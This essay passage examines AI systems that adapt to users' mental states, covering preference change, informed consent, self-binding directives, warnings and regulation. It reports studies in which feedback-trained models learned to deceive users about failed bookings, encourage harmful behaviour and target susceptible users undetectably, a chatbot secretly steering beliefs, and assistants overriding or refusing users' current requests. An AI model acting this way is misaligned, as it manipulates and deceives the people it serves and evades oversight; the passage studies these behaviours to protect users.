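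Even a machine with the right aim has to decide how much an emotional choice reveals. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the formula that researchers most often use, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to:

exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses what is best for her. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always chooses the best option. If one option is better for her than another by one unit of utility, she picks it 95% of the time when β is 3, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.5. A system that lowered β whenever its sensors suggested distress would give much less weight to her choices at those times.

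Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors have patterns and aren't merely random. Behaviour alone can't show which choices are errors, and they cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. The same behaviour fits both a person who wants something and pursues it sensibly and a person who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes. Designers therefore have to give a machine assumptions about when people choose well. If they assume that fear always distorts judgment, the machine will learn to disregard frightened people even when they have something to fear.

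A person who knows that a machine is learning from her can choose her actions to teach it. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, gives the example of someone who values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. If she were making just two items on her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. But a robot, Robbie, is watching, and will then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. So she gives up two cents on her own items to show Robbie that she has almost no preference between them.

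She couldn't do this so easily if Robbie learned from her brain's responses, which people may be unable to control. Reading her emotions might give Robbie more evidence about her preferences, but she would have less say in what it learns.

### Learning what one likes, and being changed

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to sewage. If he tried it and liked it, he would learn about a preference he already had, which is an update. A preference change alters what a person wants without giving her any new evidence about what she wanted before. Russell gives drugs and brain surgery as extreme examples. Victor, the pianist whose implant ended his passion for music, underwent a preference change.

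Either could explain why some people in the month-long ChatGPT trial came to prefer confiding in an AI. Both can feel to the person like finding out what they like.

Preference change raises the question of whether a machine should act on what a person wants now or on what she will want later. Russell adds that changing one's preferences seems to have no rational basis, since someone who prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo an experience that would make her choose B. Yet any useful assistant is likely to affect a person's preferences, so a machine can't just leave them as they are.

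Russell suggests that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. These concern the process of change, not its result. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. She would be expressing a meta-preference if she were willing to let her tastes develop through travel, or through debate with people from other moral traditions, without knowing where they would end up. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, though he notes that some people would dispute the label. A neutral process isn't necessarily desirable. For example, nobody expects to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head.

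This resembles John Christman's account of autonomy, in which it matters whether a person would accept the way a desire developed. It would also help Ana instruct her assistant. For example, she could allow it to suggest unfamiliar music but forbid it to praise her whenever she agrees with it.

One difficulty is that a system can change meta-preferences too, just as Lena's implant may have caused her to approve of it. Another is that people seldom have to choose between ways of being changed, so their behaviour gives a machine little evidence of which ones they would accept. Asking them directly would help, as long as the machine asked before it had much influence over their answers. Russell says we need to better understand how preferences form, but he expects that people who understood this would be tempted to engineer "better" ones. He urges extreme caution about doing that on a large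 scale.

### A right to mental security

Russell also proposes a right to mental security, which he defines as the right to live in a largely true information environment. People tend to believe what they see and hear, so fabricated recordings and large numbers of false online identities can easily mislead them. He recognises that the right would conflict with freedom of expression, which in many countries protects people who spread falsehoods. The remedies he favours are mostly fact-checking and better reputation systems, such as hotel sites that accept reviews only from people who have paid for a room. But he thinks it should at least be possible to penalise people who fabricate recordings of real individuals.

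This right would protect less than a right to mental integrity. It could cover a companion app that falsely claims to suffer when its user leaves. It would not cover an accurate sales offer that arrives when Ana is lonely, or an electrical current that lifts her mood without her consent, because both can work without giving her false information.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Russell later worked on a mathematical version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). The paper starts from the usual model, in which a single reward function scores everything an AI system does, and makes the score also depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ. This state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what the system does. The system's actions can change θ, and therefore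 how she judges those actions.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob hates the idea and scores it at −100. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and scores each further exposure at +100. Whenever the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. If Bob judges each action by the state he is in at the time, the total over *H* steps is:

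R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θ_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

Here a₀ is the system's first action and θ₀ is Bob's state when it occurs. The horizon, *H*, is the number of steps the system takes into account.

| Horizon | Scores if the system always influences Bob | Total | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 steps | −100, +100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | −100, +100, +100 | +100 | 0 |
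| 4 steps | −100, +100, +100, +100 | +200 | 0 |

Influencing Bob scores the same as not influencing him over two steps, and higher over three or more. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist against his wishes, and he will be pleased with the result. Those three steps score −300 under his uninfluenced preferences but +300 under his influenced ones.

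Bob's new state lasts only as long as the system keeps renewing it, so it is more like a mood than a settled conviction. The same calculation could apply to a companion app that makes its user anxious and then comforts her. If she dislikes the first worrying message but values each reassurance that follows, her ratings could reward the app for causing the anxiety.

The scores alone don't show that the influence is bad. If the example used piano lessons, which a child hates at first and then loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the same scores would describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts that the mathematics leaves out.

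Shortening the horizon to two steps would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but it can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it. A system with a longer horizon accounts for that loss of trust, which Carroll and colleagues give as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Whose preferences should count

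Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose when preferences can change. The objectives differ in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person judges each moment as she feels at that moment | The system may gain by changing her, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person she ends up as judges everything | The system can do anything that her final self will approve of |
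| Initial reward | The person she was at the start judges everything | It can stop her from growing, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The people she would have become without the system judge it | It gives up on helping her to improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
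| Myopic reward | Only the present step counts | It can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One "correct" set of preferences judges everything | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every self she could become must rate the system at least as highly as its doing nothing | Often, doing nothing is the only option that passes |

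Their example of Alice shows why it is hard to choose between these objectives. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Following her original wishes would mean overruling her current request. But an assistant that aimed only at her final satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she enjoyed eating badly, which would have horrified her earlier self.

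Following a person's original wishes can also go wrong when nobody tries to stop the person from changing. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An assistant that followed his original wishes would keep encouraging him anyway.

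Requiring every possible self to benefit seems the safest of the eight objectives. It would allow a tutor whose pupils would be glad of the lessons whatever they came to care about. But Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system could only leave him alone. The objective would also rule out any therapy that a patient resents now but would value later.

These deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They seriously challenge Russell's approach because the system in them already knows exactly what each possible self wants. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask what Bob wants, but even perfect knowledge of both his selves wouldn't settle which one it should serve.

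Meta-preferences could help to solve the problem of changing preferences. The model can't represent them directly, so Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another. However, a score might not be enough. If Bob put a penalty of 1,000 on being turned into a conspiracy theorist, influencing him would still produce a higher total reward from the thirteenth step onward. To protect him from a system that plans far ahead, his meta-preference would have to be a limit that no later satisfaction could outweigh.

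Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count, and an AI system might manage this too. They also point out that their model leaves out the strong commercial pressures on real systems.

### Training on users' approval

A real training experiment produced a similar problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more of the conversations that users liked and fewer of those they disliked, and repeated the process several times. The results differed across four settings:

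- When users were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

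These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users gave such ratings, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

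Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, someone who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the targeting model and the original. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, in this case the kind of person using the system.

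The attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them, which was harder to detect.

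When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but the finding is still a reason not to trust a system just because it expresses concern for its users.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harm in some cases. Most importantly for state-adaptive systems, the model responded to lasting traits in a written description, not to a passing mood. The same kind of training could use any cue that predicts approval, including signs of loneliness, but this experiment didn't test that. The problem wasn't limited to one small model, since harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times its size. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people,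 by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

Russell's approach would treat a good rating as evidence of what a user wants instead of as the goal. A machine with an accurate model of human weaknesses would learn little from praise it had won by flattering a user, so it would have no reason to seek more of it. Such a machine should lack much of the incentive that Williams and colleagues found. The approach would help less if the flattery had changed what the user wanted, because her praise would then be accurate evidence of her new preferences.

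### Whether preferences are the right aim

In *Humanity Compatible* (2023), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright objects to making machines aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. Following Immanuel Kant, Wright holds that people can choose for moral reasons, not just pursue what they happen to want, and that their rights rest on this capacity. Wright therefore proposes that machines interpret what people do as attempts to act autonomously.

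A patient might refuse a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be best for her. Wright fears that a machine built to satisfy preferences would infer that she "really" wants it and force or manipulate her into having it. A machine that respected her autonomy would treat the refusal as her decision and then offer to help her with the fear.

Wright is not quite fair to Russell in saying that an economic theory of preferences can only treat the patient's refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. Russell accepts that people sometimes act against their own preferences, as Harriet did when she slapped Alice. But accepting this strengthens Wright's objection, because a machine that can attribute the patient's refusal to fear rather than to her real preferences has a reason to discount what she says. An estimate of her fear would also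 help it choose when to ask again.

In many cases, both approaches would recommend helping the patient calm down and then asking her. They could differ if she stayed frightened and kept refusing. Wright's machine would have to accept her refusal, while Russell's would have to judge how much the refusal revealed about what she wanted.

Russell replies to this kind of worry in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He says people don't want to lose their abilities or depend too much on machines, so their preferences include autonomy. A well-designed machine would therefore help only in ways that preserved their autonomy. It would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

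The reply shows that Russell's machine wouldn't ignore autonomy. But if autonomy is one preference among many, a large enough gain in comfort or health could outweigh it, and Wright's objection is that a person's right to decide shouldn't depend on such a calculation. The preference for autonomy can also fade. Someone whose assistant has handled every difficult conversation for years may no longer want to handle them herself, and a machine that served only her current preferences would have less reason to encourage her to do so.

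Russell recognises this danger. He thinks machines might advise people to keep their skills, but people might overrule them because learning takes effort and the machines can already do the work. He proposes a cultural movement to make people value autonomy and ability more. He admits that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with the help of very capable machines. That is hard to reconcile with his own warning about such engineering, unless people chose the change through a process they had already accepted.

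Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give machines a different aim because, in their view, people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, often for a particular situation. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply is judging how good it is as a reply, not whether years of such replies would be good for her. They think satisfying preferences is a reasonable aim for a system with a narrow task, such as planning a trip. But they think an assistant that accompanies someone through life should follow the standards of a good assistant, much as professionals follow the standards of their roles.

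Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify an incentive to influence users that remains even when users can set the system's task. Suppose a companion app scores 9 when a user asks to be cheered up and feels better, but only 5 when she asks for help finding a new job. If the app tries to maximise its total score, it gains by persuading her to ask for cheering up. One solution would be a system that does its best at whatever task the user sets but has no preference between tasks, so that it gains nothing by influencing her choice. They say that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

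Standards for a role can rule out some kinds of influence even if we haven't decided which of a person's selves should count. A good human assistant doesn't talk clients into wanting less to make the job easier, even if they would be happy with the result. That rule would protect Bob, but it wouldn't settle whether Alice's assistant should order the fast food. It also matters who writes the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. If the companies that sell AI companions wrote them alone, they might define a good companion as one that its users never leave.

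## How informed choice can be protected

People can protect themselves from unwanted influence by refusing it, but only if the company asks them properly and respects the answer. Medicine has the most developed account of what proper asking involves. By that account, a person's consent is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. Disclosure: whoever is asking has told her the facts that matter to the decision.
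2. Understanding: she has grasped those facts.
3. Capacity: she is able to weigh them and reach a decision.
4. Voluntariness: nobody is forcing or improperly pressuring her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that people consent to an act under a particular description. If Ana agrees to let her earbuds track her mood "to support her wellbeing", she has not agreed to let a company use the same readings to time its sales offers.

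### How adaptive systems strain each condition

Disclosure is difficult because a system that learns from its user may do things its makers didn't foresee. Early drug trials offer a partial answer, since patients can validly consent before anyone knows all the side effects, provided their doctors tell them so. But a drug doesn't change after the patient agrees to take it. *From trade-offs to translation* (2026), a roadmap for neurotechnology, concludes that one-time consent is not enough for closed-loop devices, because they keep changing after people start using them.

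*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a problem it calls neuroadaptive overfitting, in which the AI layer of a brain-computer interface gets better at its immediate task while the results that matter to the user in the long run get worse. For example, a speech implant might become faster by finishing sentences in ways its user accepts but didn't quite mean. A company couldn't predict those sentences in a consent form, but it can still disclose what it rewards the system for, what the system may change and what the system must never do.

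Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a person's consent can be valid even if she fails to understand some of what the other party had a duty to disclose. This matters because a form that lists every risk may be too long for anyone to absorb. A harder problem is that a person can't know what it is like to have a device lift her mood until one has done it. Some philosophers think her consent is still valid if she realises how little she understands and wants to go ahead anyway. That seems right for a short trial she can stop, but less so for a change that might alter what she cares about.

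The state a system detects in a person may also impair their judgment, and so their capacity to consent. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* notes that a device that stimulates the brain could even act on the processes a person needs to give consent. The review treats consent as a continuing process in which researchers and clinicians keep checking the person's capacity. Research practice seems to fall short of this. In the studies covered by *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, most researchers reported obtaining consent, but only five papers looked at how patients had made the decision. In one of the five, the researchers tested patients' capacity and excluded some as a result.

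Voluntariness suffers when a system can choose the moment to ask, and it suffers more if the system can ask again. Suppose there is a 5% chance on any evening that Ana would agree to share her brain data. If the company asks once, she will probably refuse. If it asks every evening for a month, and the evenings are independent, the chance that she agrees at least once is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A company seeking a user's consent needs the user to agree only once, because consent usually lasts until the user withdraws it, while a refusal lasts only until the company asks again. An estimate of the user's mood would let the company ask when the user is more likely to agree, and so get consent with fewer requests. The simplest remedy is to make a refusal last as long as consent would.

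According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent needs to be more robust when an intervention is riskier or more private, or when the person proposing it has a conflict of interest. A suggestion to take a break might need only a clear setting, while brain stimulation from a company that also sells subscriptions needs much more robust consent.

### Binding one's later self

A person whose judgment is sometimes poor could decide in advance how others should treat her at those times. Psychiatric patients can do this with a self-binding directive, in which they instruct clinicians to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Roman name for Odysseus. In the *Odyssey*, he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death.

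Many people who might use such directives like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed survey responses from 565 people with the condition. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding, mostly because illness distorts their thinking. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. But 12% rejected it, and two-fifths of those said that their thinking when unwell could be valid. The support may be somewhat inflated, because fewer than 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

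A self-binding directive would be pointless if the patient could cancel it during the crisis it was written for. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, therefore defines these directives as irrevocable in the circumstances the patient wrote them for. Authors disagree about whether the patient must also have lost the capacity to decide before doctors can enforce a directive. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that doctors would usually enforce even though the patient is probably still legally competent. Under the model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, doctors could enforce a directive only after assessing that the patient had lost capacity.

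The second model is easier to defend. When a competent person changes her mind, we normally follow her latest decision, and it isn't clear why having signed something earlier should change that. The model has a drawback, since many patients want treatment to start before anyone can be sure they have lost capacity.

The deeper objection is that a directive lets an earlier self rule a later one. This objection is much stronger when the change lasts than when an illness comes and goes, because a patient with a recurring illness has usually been through it before and can revise the directive each time she recovers. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports cases in which patients' personalities shifted after brain stimulation, which raises the question of which self had consented. Some of the authors it reviews want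 doctors to respect both selves. If the change is lasting and the later self can reason, she should have the final say about her own life, though her doctors should check whether the device changed her mind, as they should with the pianist who no longer cares about music.

An AI assistant could also hold people to their past without any directive. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people in which some assistants prioritized a picture of the user built up in earlier exchanges over the user's current instruction. When an assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. When an assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. An assistant enforcing a user's own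 earlier rule should therefore tell her so rather than quietly do something else.

For consumer devices, it makes sense to treat limits a user sets on the company differently from permission she gives it to act on her. Ana could forbid all sales offers after ten at night and require a day's delay before she can lift the ban. She would lose very little if she later regretted the rule. But she should not be able to authorise her earbuds in advance to keep stimulating her brain after she tells them to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to waive the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. Psychiatry makes exceptions, but a clinician assesses the patient in those cases. Earbuds only estimate her mood, and most people who are sad or frightened can still decide for themselves.

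Legal recognition alone doesn't make self-binding directives common. The Netherlands has had a law on them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients complete one. A similar setting in an app would be easier to use, but also easier to choose without much thought.

### Eight protective measures

A company can ask for one permission to sense a person's state and another to act on its estimate of that state. Separate permissions help with disclosure because the company has to describe each use, and with voluntariness because the person can accept one use and refuse another. They fail if the company asks so many questions that people agree to everything just to make the questions stop. They also can't prevent a company that already has the readings from breaking its promises and misusing them.

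People understand a system better when they can see and correct its estimate of their mental state. If Ana can see that her earbuds have classed her as lonely when she is just concentrating, she will learn how far to trust them. Her correction has to change what the system does, not only what the screen shows. Xu and colleagues make this a requirement, which they call contestability. Showing the estimate can backfire if she starts to believe the display over her own feelings. Each correction also gives the company a more accurate label for training its software, so she should be able to correct an estimate without sharing the correction with the company.

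A ban on sales offers and consent requests during detected distress protects people whose capacity to decide may be reduced. With the distress detector described earlier, the ban would cut the share of distressed people among those who receive a request from 10% to 2.7%, or 20 out of 740. But software rewarded for sales could learn to find the 20 people the detector missed, so the company should also stop the software from timing requests based on expected sales.

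Waiting periods can also protect informed choice, without detecting the user's mood. If an agreement takes effect only when the user confirms it the next day, a passing mood matters much less. Waiting periods don't help someone whose low mood lasts for months, and they are harmful when a person needs help immediately. A company can also send reminders during the waiting period, unless the rules forbid it.

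Processing on the device makes the disclosure more likely to stay true, because readings that never leave the earbuds can't end up in a use Ana wasn't told about. It doesn't stop the earbuds from manipulating her, and the device's responses can still reveal her state to others. If it answers a seller's request with "not now" whenever it detects distress, a seller who gets that answer can infer that the chance she is distressed is 31% instead of 10%. Delivering all offers at a fixed time she has chosen would avoid this.

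An equally good non-adaptive mode helps keep the choice voluntary by giving people an acceptable alternative. The company could undermine this by letting that mode become slow and outdated. Sometimes the two modes can't be equal because the adaptation itself is the benefit, as it may be with an implant that responds to brain rhythms. In those cases, it is fair for a user who refuses adaptation to lose only the benefits that depend on the system's estimate of her state. She should not lose customer support or pay a higher price.

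Being able to leave a service easily keeps consent voluntary after the first day. A visible exit button is not enough, because companion apps already respond to users' goodbyes with messages urging them to stay, and a copy of a user's history is of little use if no other service can read it. The option to leave also gives the least protection to people who depend most on the service. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a review of brain-computer interfaces in elderly care, warns that some users may accept a device under pressure from relatives or carers. Those users could also find it hard to give the device up.

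Outside audits let users rely on disclosures they can't check themselves. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists independent audits of safety policies among its measures for developers, along with telling users when a system's output is meant to influence them. An auditor who reads only the policy will miss what the software has learned, and one who samples conversations at random may miss behaviour aimed at a few susceptible people. For Ana's earbuds, a better test would check whether sales offers cluster around times when her estimated mood is low.

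### Whether warnings work

An approach that takes fewer resources is to warn people while a system is trying to influence them. The results depend heavily on the content of the warning.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a detailed kind of warning. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, chosen at random, an interface called DISARM exposed what it was doing:

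- After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative.
- A tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
- Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the tactic, its likely effect on them and the hidden aim it served.
- A summary counted the tactics across the whole conversation.

The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without DISARM. On a scale from 0 to 100, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. With DISARM, the average was 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who saw the disclosures also thought the chatbot was much less ethical, but their willingness to act on its advice fell less sharply. They carried on without any resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

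This is good evidence that exposing a hidden aim can protect people, but DISARM's tags came from the tactic the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply, which a real tool would not have access to. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels matched those of human annotators barely more often than chance, and the humans agreed only moderately with each other. The company that runs a chatbot could provide such tags most easily but has the least reason to do so.

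Every participant in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell from the results whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious, even of good advice. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so we don't know how many would otherwise have left, which may be the best response to a manipulative adviser. The researchers measured beliefs right after a single conversation, but people may come to ignore warnings they see every day.

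A vaguer warning had almost no effect in three experiments by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They showed 1,767 people political advertisements, some of which matched the viewer's personality. Half of the matched advertisements came with a popup. In the later two experiments, its message was that the text seemed to be in a style "tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

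| Experiment | Not matched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warning lowered the ratings by 0.08 points at most. Some participants may have taken it as a recommendation, since an advertisement tailored to them might be more relevant. The ratings don't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from clicking.

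The two studies differ too much for us to be sure why only one kind of warning worked. The most plausible reason is that people learned from DISARM that the chatbot was working against them and how, while they learned from the popup only that a message suited them. If so, the label "personalised for you" would help Ana little, and "You are seeing this because you seem lonely, and lonely people buy more" would help her more. Even that label would only give her information, which restores disclosure but not capacity. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

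### Detecting distress in order to protect people

Some of these protections create a dilemma. A company can't hold back offers from distressed users unless it knows who is distressed, and it could use the same software to target them. Prégent and Grinbaum recommend collecting only necessary data, but also identifying vulnerable users from their behaviour over many sessions. In one of their training exercises, a chatbot user says he is panicking and asks for privacy. Participants have to decide whether the chatbot should alert someone else and, if so, whether it should tell him.

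Companies can avoid much of the dilemma by giving every user the same protections. A next-day confirmation, a ban on timing sales by mood and an easy exit don't require estimating how a user feels. Where a system does have to respond to distress, Xu and colleagues propose that it infer only what it needs for its next response and then discard that inference. The system can detect that agreeing with a user's suspicions would be dangerous without diagnosing a mental illness or storing a label that the user is vulnerable.

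In an emergency, such as when someone says he is about to hurt himself, protecting his life can justify seeking help even against his wishes. His own words are far better evidence of an emergency than a sensor reading. Ordinary sadness doesn't justify telling anyone. A company that plans to alert others in emergencies should explain this before people start confiding in its chatbot.

The other charge is paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A rule that stops a company from pitching to Ana when she is lonely is not seriously paternalistic, because she can still buy whatever she likes. Her assistant would be acting paternalistically if it refused to place an order because it thought she was too sad. Yang collected users' public complaints about assistants of this kind. In one, an assistant refused an unrelated technical request, citing an earlier remark about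 poor sleep, and persisted after the user asked it to go ahead.

A distressed person's refusal should also count for more than her agreement. Medical practice already works somewhat like this. Doctors generally may not force treatment on a patient who refuses it because of a misunderstanding, even though her agreement might not be valid if it rested on the same misunderstanding. Ana should be able to stop her earbuds in any mood, but new permissions can wait until the next day. The wait shouldn't apply to help that she herself asks for and can easily undo, such as the calming voice, because that would deny her support when she most wants it.

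### Setting up Ana's earbuds

A good consent procedure for Ana's earbuds could go like this:

1. The earbuds arrive with all sensing and stimulation off, and work as ordinary earbuds. Ana chooses a time to set up the rest.
2. The company asks a separate question about each use. She allows the earbuds to detect tiredness and suggest breaks, and to detect when she is upset and soften the assistant's voice. She refuses to let her mood affect sales offers. She is curious about mood stimulation but undecided.
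3. For a week, the earbuds show her their estimates without acting on them. She marks the ones that seem wrong, and her corrections stay on the device. At the end, the company checks her understanding by asking how often the alarms were right.
4. The company tells her what it rewards the software for and sets limits on what the software may learn to change. It may adjust when it suggests a break and how it phrases the suggestion. It may not start commenting on her friendships unless she agrees to that too.
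5. She writes instructions for her later self. She wants no offers after ten at night, and a day's delay before she can lift that rule. She also names some things she would not want to stop caring about, including her sister and her choir.
6. She decides to try stimulation for two weeks, with a warning before each pulse and a button that stops it at once. It then switches itself off. After a week without it, the company asks whether she wants to continue and reminds her of what she wrote.
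7. The company repeats the main questions once a year, and whenever it wants to go beyond the agreed limits. If she refuses something, it doesn't ask again until the next yearly review. She can leave at any time and take her history with her.

The third step mainly supports her understanding, and the fourth makes disclosure possible even though nobody can predict exactly what the software will learn. The week without stimulation in the sixth step protects her capacity to decide, because she chooses while the current is not affecting her mood. This protection is imperfect, since the effects might outlast the current or she might miss the stimulation. The limit on repeated requests helps keep her choice voluntary.

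Suppose Ana feels lonely at eleven one night and tries to turn on sales offers. The assistant reminds her of her own rule and says the change will take effect tomorrow if she still wants it. She can still open a shop's website herself. If she turns off the stimulation instead, it stops immediately, and the assistant doesn't ask why.

Few people would go through all these steps for a pair of earbuds, and most don't need to. Someone who wants only the break suggestions could stop after the third step. The full procedure is for stimulation, where a mistake could alter the judgment the user would need to notice it. Even the full procedure depends on the company keeping its promises when it could earn more by breaking them.

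## What ethical standards and laws require

Voluntary standards can guide engineers who already want to protect users' choices, but a company can usually ignore them without penalty. Laws can impose penalties, but as of December 2026 few are written specifically for state-adaptive systems. The laws that affect these systems protect people's decisions, the information that sensors collect about their minds, or children who might come to depend on a chatbot.

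### Voluntary standards

The standard closest to this subject is IEEE 7014-2024, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an engineers' association. It gives guidance on developing, using and retiring systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy (IEEE, 2024). It covers any system that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. According to the IEEE working group, its purpose is to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. In June 2026 the association published an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or "empathic partners" (IEEE, 2026). The extension is a recommended practice, so its advice to designers is not mandatory.

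IEEE 7014 is free to download, and a company can follow only part of it without facing consequences. The standard would have more influence if a hospital required compliance before buying a device, or if a court used it to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care.

Two international recommendations cover devices that read or stimulate the brain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted nine principles for neurotechnology in 2019. Under these principles, governments and companies should assess safety, protect personal brain data and watch for misuse. The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the second recommendation in November 2025. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that this recommendation urges governments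 to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse by employers and sellers, and warns of products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency. It is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments, but it isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Member states report to UNESCO on what they have done, but nobody inspects the companies.

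AI developers also publish rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from steering users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence or making emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

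These rules are more specific than the international recommendations, and developers can train models to follow them. But they govern only what a model writes. In version B of Ana's case, a separate scheduling program could wait until the earbuds classed her as lonely, then request a polite, accurate sales message from the model. The model would have followed its rules, because it would have no information about why the message was requested at that moment. Developers mostly test compliance themselves, and Williams and colleagues found that ordinary tests can miss a model that manipulates only a few susceptible users.

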